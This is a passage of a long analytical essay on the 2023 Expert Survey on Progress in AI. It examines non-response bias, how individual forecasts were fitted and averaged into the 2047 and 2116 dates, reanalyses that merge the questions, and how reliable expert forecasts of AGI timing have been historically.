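About 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so very few gave up in annoyance partway through. Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that if many people had stayed away because they expected to dislike the questions, more of those who started would have quit when they saw them. Her argument is reasonable, but the completion rate is indirect evidence about the 15,189 people who never looked at the questions.

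Grace also points out that only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an answer meant for people particularly interested in the subject. She treats this as a rough upper limit on the share who belong to the AI safety community. If all of them belonged to it, gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2047, and would make up only 3% of a representative sample, correcting for this would lower the average probability for 2047 from 50% to 47%. So a small group of enthusiasts can't explain the forecast. But the 10.3% figure doesn't rule out a milder effect, in which thousands of people with slightly more interest in AI's future were slightly more willing to spend 15 minutes on the survey.

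### Extinction and dates need separate evidence

Most of Grace's published defence concerns the survey's most famous result, that the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. Some of her arguments about that result are strong. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social impacts of AGI gave the same median of 5%. If the least worried 5% had left before the extinction question, and another 5% had skipped it, the true median would still be 5%.

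The second argument works because so many people answer exactly 5% that removing some respondents from one end doesn't change the median. This doesn't hold for the HLMI date, which comes from an average of individual curves and so moves whenever one group gets more or less weight.

A direct test would compare the dates given by people who had thought a lot about when HLMI will arrive with those given by people who hadn't. The paper breaks down the dates by region of study, time in the field, citations and venue, but not by how much respondents had thought about the question. AI Impacts has posted the anonymised data, so anyone could make the comparison.

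The nearest published test is a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). It asked how familiar they were with AI safety. Among the 289 people in the analysis of dates, familiarity did not predict the date, and the estimated effect was slightly towards later dates. Whether people thought the technology would be good or bad for humanity did not predict the date either. This is some evidence that attracting too many safety-minded researchers would not have made the ESPAI date much earlier. But 289 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the link between familiarity and dates may have grown stronger since 2019.

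### The criticism of the organisers

Soon after the 2023 results came out, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers, including one about the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy, one of the funders, promotes effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and counts AI among the main threats to humanity. Some researchers suspected that the movement's concerns had shaped the questions.

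Grace replies that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money also goes to respondents, and she thinks it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias while trying to introduce it. This is a good answer to the charge of rigging the results, but it doesn't address the possibility that the organisers' interests influence which questions they ask, and therefore who is willing to answer.

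Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume HLMI would eventually be built. The question about HLMI's date didn't require this, and people could answer "never". But if researchers who doubt that HLMI is possible tend to refuse the whole survey, the results would be missing some of the latest dates. Among the criticisms of the survey, this is the clearest reason to think the published date is too early.

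We can put an upper limit on part of this effect. If all 492 people who opened the survey and left had answered and given HLMI no chance by 2047, the average probability for that year would have been about 42% rather than 50%. The real effect of their leaving must be much smaller, because some of them surely left for lack of time. In 2024 Grace gave non-respondents a link for explaining their refusal. Only 12 people used it, and two of them said they refused partly to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

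Others may have refused because they recognised the organisers. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation. The logos made no systematic difference to the response rate, which was 8–9% before reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment. Even in a careful one, the response rate could stay the same if a logo attracted one kind of researcher and repelled another in equal numbers.

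Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She guessed that the survey would attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". The low response from highly cited authors supports her guess about junior people.

The 15% response rate is respectable for a survey of this size, but a survey with a typical response rate can still be biased. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and predicts only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A sceptic commenting on AI Impacts' announcement noted that leading medical journals ask for at least 60%, and proposed paying a smaller random sample $100 each. Grace answered that she had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it had lowered the response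 rate. Her later FAQ still lists paying some people much more than $50 as a way to estimate the remaining bias. Even a few hundred answers from people who had ignored the ordinary invitation would help replace the invented 40% in the calculation above with a measured figure.

### Two other surveys of AI researchers

A team at University College London ran a larger survey in the summer of 2024 and first reported it in *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods in more detail. The team wrote to a random selection of people who had posted AI papers on a public repository since 2020, sent two reminders and did not pay respondents.

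The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, while Grace puts it at 4%. Both figures are correct, because the team counts everyone who started the survey and Grace counts only the responses that were analysed. To compare the surveys fairly, the table gives every response rate as a share of all emails sent, including those to dead addresses, so ESPAI's rate is slightly below 15%.

| | ESPAI 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 |
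|---|---|---|---|
| People emailed | 20,066 | 99,516 | 2,652 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (16%) | 7,595 (8%) | – |
| Finished | 2,650 (13%) | 5,318 (5%) | – |
| Responses counted | 2,778 (14%) | 4,260 (4%) | 524 (20%), of which 296 (11%) for forecasts |

ESPAI did better than the London survey at every stage, probably in part because it paid respondents. The London survey has more respondents, but by the formula above, the larger sample does not reduce its non-response bias.

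It also can't confirm or contradict ESPAI's dates, because it had no question about when AGI will arrive. The closest question was whether AGI, which the team left undefined, is "inevitable", and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Someone who agrees might expect AGI in 2030 or in 2300. Still, critics of ESPAI, using their own questions, found that about half of researchers expect AGI to arrive at some point.

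Only 3% of respondents in London's survey named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. This is compatible with ESPAI's 5% chance of extinction, though people sometimes contrast the two results. A researcher can think extinction is 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

Respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. This is close to the HLMI dates from the 2016 and 2022 rounds of ESPAI, although the bar is lower in some ways. As in ESPAI, respondents were more likely than nonrespondents to be academics and less likely to be highly cited. But 214 of the 524 respondents gave no answer to the forecasting questions. Unlike the low counts in ESPAI, this may mean that people declined to forecast, though part of the reason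 may be a technical error that left some questions out of some people's surveys.

The agreement between the two surveys doesn't settle the complaint about ESPAI's organisers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, two of the 2019 survey's researchers, had also worked with Grace on the 2016 round, and Open Philanthropy helped fund both projects. The organisers' reputation or choice of questions could therefore have attracted the same kind of respondent both times.

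### Whether publishing AI papers is the right qualification

Authorship at a leading venue is a sensible requirement for a survey of what AI researchers believe. It is clear, anyone can check it, and the organisers can't bend it to include their friends. Mitchell objects that the six venues leave out the main conferences on AI ethics. Respondents from the four venues added in 2023 agreed with those from the original two, but none of the four specialises in ethics, so we can't infer from this agreement what ethics researchers would have said.

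The requirement is harder to defend as a way of learning when AGI will arrive. One paper with several co-authors is enough to qualify, and respondents had worked in their area for a median of only five years. Most of them know one part of AI well. HLMI also depends on robots, chip production, investment and the cost of human labour, and writing a paper on image recognition doesn't teach anyone much about those. People who expect little of AI may also be less likely to make a career of it, which would skew the pool of possible respondents toward those who expect more.

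If knowledge of AI helped much in predicting when AGI will arrive, we might expect experienced researchers to give different dates from beginners. Grace and her team found that neither time in the field nor citations had a significant effect on the dates, though they compared small groups. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and reject the idea that researchers have "privileged access" to the future. They cite sociological work suggesting that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step away. On that view, the very wide spread of dates in ESPAI, which is lost when only the median is reported, may reflect what researchers know about the difficulty of the problem.

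Grace accepts that her respondents are not skilled forecasters. She argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. That is a good reason to consult AI researchers, but it doesn't justify leaving out everyone else.

The publication requirement may also become less suitable over time. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that as companies take over AI research, secrecy could make it harder to learn what researchers think. Industry authors are already underrepresented in ESPAI. One conference paper is enough to get a doctoral student invited, but the survey doesn't contact people in industry who have stopped publishing or never did, even if they train the most advanced models.

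## How the answers became a single date

AI Impacts calculated the year 2047 from 1,714 people's usable answers about HLMI. Each answer consisted of three years, each paired with a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Other choices of method would also be reasonable, and some of them move the dates by decades.

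### From three numbers to a curve

Nobody can average the raw answers directly, because half of the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities. A full curve for each person solves this, since it gives a probability for every year. Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times. A gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey, and its density *t* years later is proportional to

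t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ).

The scale θ stretches or squeezes the whole curve along the time axis. The shape k sets the relative spacing of the 10%, 50% and 90% years. For each respondent, the software searches for the k and θ that minimize the sum of squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities.

In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 closely matches these answers, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those points.

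A gamma curve fits other answers badly. It has only two adjustable numbers, so once it passes through two of a person's points, the rest of the curve is fixed. Suppose someone says 10% in 10 years, 50% in 20 years and 90% in 150 years, because they think researchers will either succeed soon or get stuck for a long time. The gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90% after only 35 years and is practically at 100% by year 150.

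Adamczewski found real cases like this when he reanalysed the data in 2024. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. The fitting rule gives little weight to such an error because a probability can't exceed 100%, so at a 90% point the curve can be at most ten points too high. He informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He prefers a rule called log loss, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, and he replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three points.

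The gamma curve misrepresents some individuals' forecasts, but these repairs hardly change the combined forecast. If 15% of the curves were ten points too high in the same year, the average would be 1.5 points too high. The HLMI curve rises that much in less than a year during the two decades before 2047. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out. Adamczewski tried several other families of curves and none made a dramatic difference, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

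### From many curves to one

AI Impacts combined the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. It could have taken the median instead, and when people disagree strongly the two can be far apart. Here are three invented respondents, with the number of years each gives for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI:

- Ana: 3, 10 and 23 years
- Ben: 10, 30 and 70 years
- Carl: 50, 150 and 350 years

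Gamma curves with k = 2 and scales of about 6, 18 and 89 match all of these answers to within about a percentage point. Counting from 2023, they give the following probabilities:

| By | Ana | Ben | Carl | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 50% | 11% | under 1% | 20% | 11% |
| 2043 | 85% | 31% | 2% | 39% | 31% |
| 2053 | 96% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 2073 | 100% | 77% | 11% | 63% | 77% |
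| 2103 | 100% | 94% | 23% | 72% | 94% |
| 2173 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% | 100% |

The mean and the median both give 2053 as the year of even odds, so the headline would be the same, but the rest of the forecast is very different. The mean reaches 20% by 2033, mostly because of Ana's answer, while the median doesn't reach it until 2038. Carl's answer keeps the mean below 80% until 2148, while the median reaches 80% by 2077. If Carl changed his answer to "never", the mean could not exceed 67% in any year, and the median would not change.

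The real data follow the same pattern. For HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations in the survey, Adamczewski found that the median starts out below the mean and later overtakes it. The effect is strongest for FAOL. Most people gave it a very low probability for 2040 and 2060, but a minority gave high ones, which pulled the mean up. For 2500, a majority thought it nearly certain, but a minority of doubters pulled the mean down.

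The best argument for the mean is that if one expert says 10% and another says 1%, and you have no idea which to trust, you should give each a half chance of being right, which makes 5.5%. A popular alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which comes to about 3.2% because it puts more weight on the very low forecast. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* calls that a bad answer and defends the ordinary average. For this survey the dispute mostly doesn't matter in practice, because many respondents gave 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the geometric mean zero. Adamczewski could only make it work by capping the extreme answers, and the result resembled the ordinary mean only once he had replaced everything below about 10% or above about 90%. The ordinary mean therefore in effect ignores how extreme those answers are.

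Averaging the years instead of the probabilities fails for a different reason. A few people wrote enormous numbers, so in the fixed-probabilities framing the mean answer for a 50% chance was 1,310 years for HLMI and 784,000 years for FAOL. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* found that the same method, averaging quantiles, beat averaging probabilities for economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. But *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) tested it on 49 studies of expert judgment and found it statistically inaccurate in 28.

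Huge numbers don't distort the median as they do the mean. The median also gives the same curve whether you take it across the probabilities for each year or across the years for each probability. Adamczewski chose it for that convenience and suspected that a theorem explained it. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proves one, at least under certain conditions. It also shows that the median is better calibrated than the mean when the experts are independent and well calibrated, but nobody knows whether AI researchers meet either condition.

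A weakness of the median is that it can move a long way when only a few people change their minds. If Ben adopted Carl's view, the mean would reach 50% in about 2109, but the median would move to 2173. This is a real risk for FAOL, where the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near 100%. The mean is probably better for acting on the whole range of opinion, while the median is better for describing a typical researcher. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low".

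### Merging HLMI with FAOL

Adamczewski's other large change was to pool the answers to the two questions, giving each question equal weight. He argues that both ask, in slightly different words, when machines will be able to do all human work. The table compares his result with his rerun of the original method.

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
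| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The paper gives 2116 for FAOL where the rerun gives 2110. The difference is small next to the others.)

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from merging the answers to different questions. Adamczewski notes that for each question separately, his method and the original give very similar 50% years. If we average the published curves, giving the questions equal weight and drawing straight lines between the points in the table, the 50% year is around 2080, not far from his 2073.

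Using the median instead of the mean has a larger effect on the late dates. The mean would put the year of 80% probability between the two questions' answers, 2110 and 2843, but his median puts it at 2103, earlier than both. His merged forecast is therefore more sceptical than the HLMI forecast about the next few decades and slightly more confident about the end of the century.

Merging the two questions into a single date hides a contradiction between the researchers' answers to them. The merged date, 2073, also doesn't match either set of answers. It depends on weighting the questions equally, and there is no strong argument for doing so. Weighting them by the number of people who answered each, 1,714 and 774, would bring my figure of 2080 forward to about 2067.

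Adamczewski replies that people will quote a single number whatever the researchers do, and that reporting two results lets them pick the one they like. He adds that the original team already merged the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also disagree, so anyone who objects to merging in principle should object to that too.

The second reply is weaker than it looks, because the two framings are different ways of asking about the same event and their answers differ by 17 years, while HLMI and FAOL are defined differently and their answers differ by 69. The first reply is stronger, because people do pick one date. If there is room for only one number, 2073 represents the survey better than 2047. But most sentences can fit both dates, and "2047 or 2116, depending on the wording" shows readers how much the answer depends on the wording, which a merged date can't. Adamczewski has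 only "moderate" confidence in the merger.

### How far the respondents disagree

The narrow shaded band around the average HLMI curve in the published chart is a 95% confidence interval for the average, though it is easy to mistake for the range of expert opinion. The team calculated it with a bootstrap. They drew many new samples at random from the real respondents, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average curve for each sample. The band shows how much the average varies between these samples.

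It is narrow because the survey is large. Among people asked for their probability of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% gave answers from 4% to 75%. That suggests a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. With 1,714 respondents, the standard error of the average is then

35 / √1,714 ≈ 0.85 points,

and the 95% band extends about 1.7 points either side. Quadrupling the number of respondents would halve the width of the band and leave the disagreement exactly as it was. The band did get thinner between 2022 and 2023, and Grace and colleagues warn in their caption that this reflects the larger sample and doesn't mean opinions converged.

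Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of the individual curves, because a band containing 95% of them would cover nearly the whole chart. For automation by 2048, with both questions merged, the shaded band runs from 1% to 60%, so a quarter of respondents were below 1% and a quarter above 60%. For 2103 it runs from 25% to 100%, so at least a quarter treated full automation by then as practically certain.

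Some of that spread comes from combining answers to differently worded questions, but most of it would remain if everyone had answered the same question. The 4% to 75% range above comes from people who were all given the same wording. Identical wording also produced a wide range among people asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing. The middle 70% of them answered between 7 and 50 years, or roughly 2030 to 2073.

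Most of these people must be far wrong, whenever AGI arrives. Katja Grace accepts this in AI Impacts' FAQ, but adds that we can't tell from it whether the average is accurate. Averages of many noisy guesses are sometimes accurate because the errors cancel. They cancel only to the extent that people err in different directions, and no confidence interval can show whether they do.

The phrase "half of experts expect" causes similar confusion. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI analysed, half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030, which is a count of people. The ESPAI figure of 50% by 2047 is an average of probabilities. It could result from everyone being unsure, or from half the respondents being certain that HLMI would arrive by then and the rest being certain that it wouldn't.

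### Which date people quote

Adamczewski found seven papers that quoted a date. Six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier one, and none gave only the FAOL date. If the date in each of those six had been chosen by coin toss, the chance of all six being HLMI would be 1 in 64. The sample is small, and there are innocent explanations. The HLMI date comes first in the abstract, more people answered the HLMI question, and its phrase "every task" sounds closer to AGI.

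Journalists do the same. VentureBeat based its headline on HLMI and rounded the wait from 24 years down to 20. Such rounding is ordinary, but like the choice of question, it makes the date earlier.

Giving both dates doesn't help much if the explanation is wrong. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues opens with the 2047 date and then mentions FAOL, which it describes as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". But FAOL, like HLMI, is only about feasibility. The mistake makes the 69-year gap look reasonable, as though researchers expected the technology around mid-century and then decades of slow uptake. A policymaker could conclude that researchers have estimated how long adoption will take, when they were told to leave it out.

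The organisers, AI Impacts, described the results better in their own announcement. They wrote that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by one to five decades, a range that covers both questions, and that individuals disagreed a lot. Adamczewski suggests replacing the median year with two points on the curve, and saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and likely (80%) by 2103. This is still a simplification, since nobody answered a question about either year, but it is hard to misread as a prediction that full automation will happen in 2073.

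### How an old forecast ages

A forecast made in 2023 included some probability for years that have now passed. The average curve gave HLMI about a 10% chance of arriving by around the end of 2026. It is now December 2026, and machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people, so that 10% has to go. The remaining 90% becomes the new total. For any later year *t*, the updated chance is

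(original chance by *t* − 10%) / (100% − 10%).

This equals 50% when the original chance is 55%. The original curve is at 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, so it rises 30 points in 63 years. At a steady pace, it would reach 55% 10.5 years after 2047, which puts the new median at about 2057. The true figure is probably a little earlier, since the curve is steeper just after 2047 than later.

So the passing of just over three years makes the date about ten years later. The date moves by more than the time elapsed because each year without HLMI takes some weight away from the people who expected it soonest. Suppose it is 2033 and HLMI has not arrived. Of the invented respondents, Ana had given a 50% chance that it would not have arrived by then and Carl more than 99%, so Carl's opinion should now count for about twice as much as Ana's.

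This calculation accounts for only one thing we have learned since 2023, that HLMI hasn't arrived. There has been a great deal of other news, and most of it points towards earlier dates. For example, the 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but by autumn 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. If the remaining wait were half as long as the aged curve implies, the median would be about 2042 instead of 2057. The 2023 survey doesn't show whether its respondents would now accept such a reduction.

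The survey's history shows how badly the mechanical update can do. The 2022 round gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. Carrying that forward to October 2023 would have made the date very slightly later, but when AI Impacts asked again, the answer was 2047. Metaculus users, who can revise their forecasts at any time, also moved to earlier dates. Grace and colleagues report that the site's median fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

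Asking experts again only helps if the results come out quickly. AI Impacts took 21 months to post the results of its December 2024 round, and in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues were still using the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The method of analysis may also change between rounds. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends Adamczewski's report, and he says the organisation plans to use his code in future. A difference between rounds could then come partly from the new method, unless someone recalculates the old results in the same way.

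An update can be smaller than the original survey. If answers have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, 200 of them would be enough to estimate the average probability to within about five points. Getting that many would take about 1,350 invitations at the 2023 response rate, and paying each respondent $50 would cost $10,000. The update would have the same non-response problem as the full survey, but AI Impacts could run it every few months.

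## Whether anyone can be expert at this kind of forecast

More frequent surveys would be worth running only if AI researchers know something about when AGI will arrive. Knowing a lot about AI may not be enough to predict that. In some professions, people with decades of experience predict no better than amateurs, and psychologists have a fairly good idea why.

### When expert judgment deserves trust

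Daniel Kahneman studied how intuitive judgments go wrong, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were excellent. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), but they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable clues and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them.

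Practice builds skilled intuition only where there are patterns to learn. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, so a fire commander who has seen many fires can learn to recognize it. A stock trader also gets plenty of practice, but share prices already reflect any public information that could predict them, so there is no pattern for the trader to learn from it. Experts also can't tell by introspection whether they have the skill, because a baseless intuition can feel just as convincing as a sound one.

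In *Competence in experts* (1992), Shanteau looked for the task features that allow expertise to develop. His review found real skill among astronomers, livestock judges and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein think such mixed results are normal. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud.

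AI researchers could likewise be good at one kind of forecast and bad at another. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) lists ten features that favour good judgment, and the table applies them to two questions.

| Feature that favours experts | What will this benchmark score be next year? | When will AGI arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| The thing judged stays the same | Partly: the test is fixed, but the models change | No: both the technology and people's idea of AGI change |
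| It concerns things, not behaviour | Mostly | Only partly: investors and governments affect the date |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Yes, a published score | No |
| The problem is predictable | Fairly, from past scores | Unknown |
| People expect some errors | Yes | Yes |
| The task repeats | Yes, every year and for many tests | No |
| Feedback is available | Within a year | Hardly any before AGI arrives |
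| Objective analysis is possible | Yes | For some inputs, such as computing power |
| The problem splits into parts | Yes | Yes, but nobody knows if the list of parts is complete |
| Decision aids are common | Yes, such as trend lines | A few models, none checked against the event |

A researcher who forecasts twenty benchmark scores a year gets 200 results in a decade, which is enough to notice a habit of guessing too low. Someone who forecasts AGI learns each year only that it hasn't arrived, which fits a forecast of 2045 about as well as one of 2090. Armstrong and Sotala found that AGI forecasting has only one feature clearly favourable to expertise, which is that people expect errors.

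These findings are mainly about intuition, not forecasts worked out with a careful model. But most survey answers are probably intuitions, since few ESPAI respondents had thought a great deal about the date beforehand.

### Political experts and newspaper readers

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of experts on long-range questions. He collected forecasts of strategic and economic events from highly educated, experienced experts and compared them with what happened over about fifteen years. According to Kahneman and Klein, the experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

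Kahneman and Klein blame the poor political forecasts of Tetlock's experts on the environment rather than the experts. They argue that the twentieth century would have gone very differently if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and that nobody could have said how. They call the task impossible, but Tetlock's comparison of experts with newspaper readers doesn't show that, since the two groups could tie while both knew something. His experts also differed in accuracy. Armstrong and Sotala cite his work for the finding that forecasters do better if they stay close to the evidence and hold their theories less rigidly.

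Some technological progress is more regular than politics. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Their main example of grind is Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Thousands of engineers contribute, so their successes and failures average out, and one engineer more or fewer would hardly matter. Their example of insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem then more than a century old. They ask how anyone could estimate when it would be solved, and note that mathematicians seldom try because insight is so hard to predict.

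Nobody knows how much of the remaining work on AGI is steady, incremental effort. Tetlock's result should make us doubt forecasts that depend on a future discovery or on how governments will behave. It is much less relevant to a forecast of how much computing power companies will have in three years.

### What the founders predicted

The most famous early predictions came from a few of the field's pioneers. In 1957 Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

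Muehlhauser (2016), who checked many such quotations for the funder Open Philanthropy, thinks people exaggerate Simon's prediction, because Simon went on to list jobs that people would keep. I don't find this defence fully convincing. Simon expected people to keep those jobs because of comparative advantage, which leaves people with the work where they trail machines least, even if machines are better at everything. His claim about what machines would be technically able to do was still wrong by decades.

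The mathematician I. J. Good made unusually precise forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", so it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted that machines would start designing better machines in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

In 1970, *Life* magazine reported that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. This notorious prediction should probably not count, because Minsky denied making it and other researchers accused the journalist of inventing quotations. The article also gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". Minsky was still optimistic about AI, having written in 1967 that the problem of creating it would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

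The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to AI, did better. Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus's 1965 report for RAND was largely right about why the methods of the time would fall short. But Dreyfus would have been harder to pick out then than he is now. The librarian Mortimer Taube had attacked AI four years earlier with arguments that Muehlhauser finds unpersuasive, and Muehlhauser isn't sure he would have listened to Dreyfus either.

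### What the early surveys found

Surveys are less embarrassing than the quotations. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. It asked how long it would take to build computers with adult human-level intelligence. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that almost nothing is known about how the poll was run, or even whether Michie ran it himself.

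*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the poll's results as percentages: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. These add up to 62, so they are almost certainly numbers of people. If so, 29% chose twenty years or less, 31% chose fifty and 40% chose more than fifty. This is close to the 27%, 32% and 42% that Muehlhauser takes from another publication of the same poll.

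The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, so the median looks either quite good or decades too early, depending on what "adult human level" means. The answer is also coarse, since someone who had 35 years in mind may have rounded up to fifty, as Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism*. Still, the poll is hard to reconcile with the joke that AI researchers have always said "twenty years". Its median wait was longer than in almost all the surveys taken between 2005 and 2015, and its respondents outnumber all other recorded predictions from before 1980.

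Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They also used the term HLMI, but defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower standard than ESPAI's. They asked four groups for the years by which such a machine would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing.

| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
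| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 matches only the median among attendees of the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the replies. The median in each of the other groups was 2048 or 2050. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) observes that the participants in most of the early surveys were either mostly not AI scientists or mainly researchers and enthusiasts of human-level AI.

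Other experts were far more doubtful. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 attendees answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent said it would take more than fifty years, and another 41% said it would never happen. This question required more of machines than Müller and Bostrom's did, but that difference seems too small to explain so much disagreement.

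### The dataset of 95 predictions

The most cited evidence that experts have no special skill comes from Armstrong and Sotala. They used a collection of 257 statements about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. Of the 62 predictions that the paper calls expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Predictions do cluster around twenty years ahead, but about two-thirds fall outside that range.

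The paper concludes that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from 15 older predictions that had already failed. Problems have since emerged with both comparisons.

The comparison of experts with non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) rests on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data had no column for expertise. The 2012 paper had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than on, say, a model or an argument, so an expert who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

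Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them, and the groups did differ:

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts also cleaned the data in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, removing duplicates and survey results and adding some missing predictions, which left 65. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date is 2033 for AGI researchers (13 predictions) and 2051 for other AI researchers (16 predictions). These groups are small, and AGI researchers may give earlier dates simply because they are keener on AGI. The correction shows that experts and laypeople predict differently, but not that experts are more accurate, because most of the dates are still in the future.

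AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a statistical flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted AI, one in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By 2011, all three of the 10-year predictions have failed, but only two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. The failures lean towards short waits even though people predicted the same waits each time. If the failed predictions look like the whole set, as in the paper, then the newer predictions must differ from the old ones.

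It can be reasonable to say every year that AGI is twenty years away. Someone who gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving in each year, if it hasn't arrived already, will always expect even odds of its arrival within the next twenty years, since 0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.5. The 3.4% may be wrong, but repeating the forecast doesn't prove that it is.

The collection is also too narrow to represent expert opinion. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from early AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, or a single series of interviews. AI Impacts found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with exciting views are more eager to share them.

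AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) concludes that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but "still potentially fairly informative". That seems about right to me. Forecasting AGI has most of the features that make experts fail, but the historical record is too small and muddled to prove that they have failed at it.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

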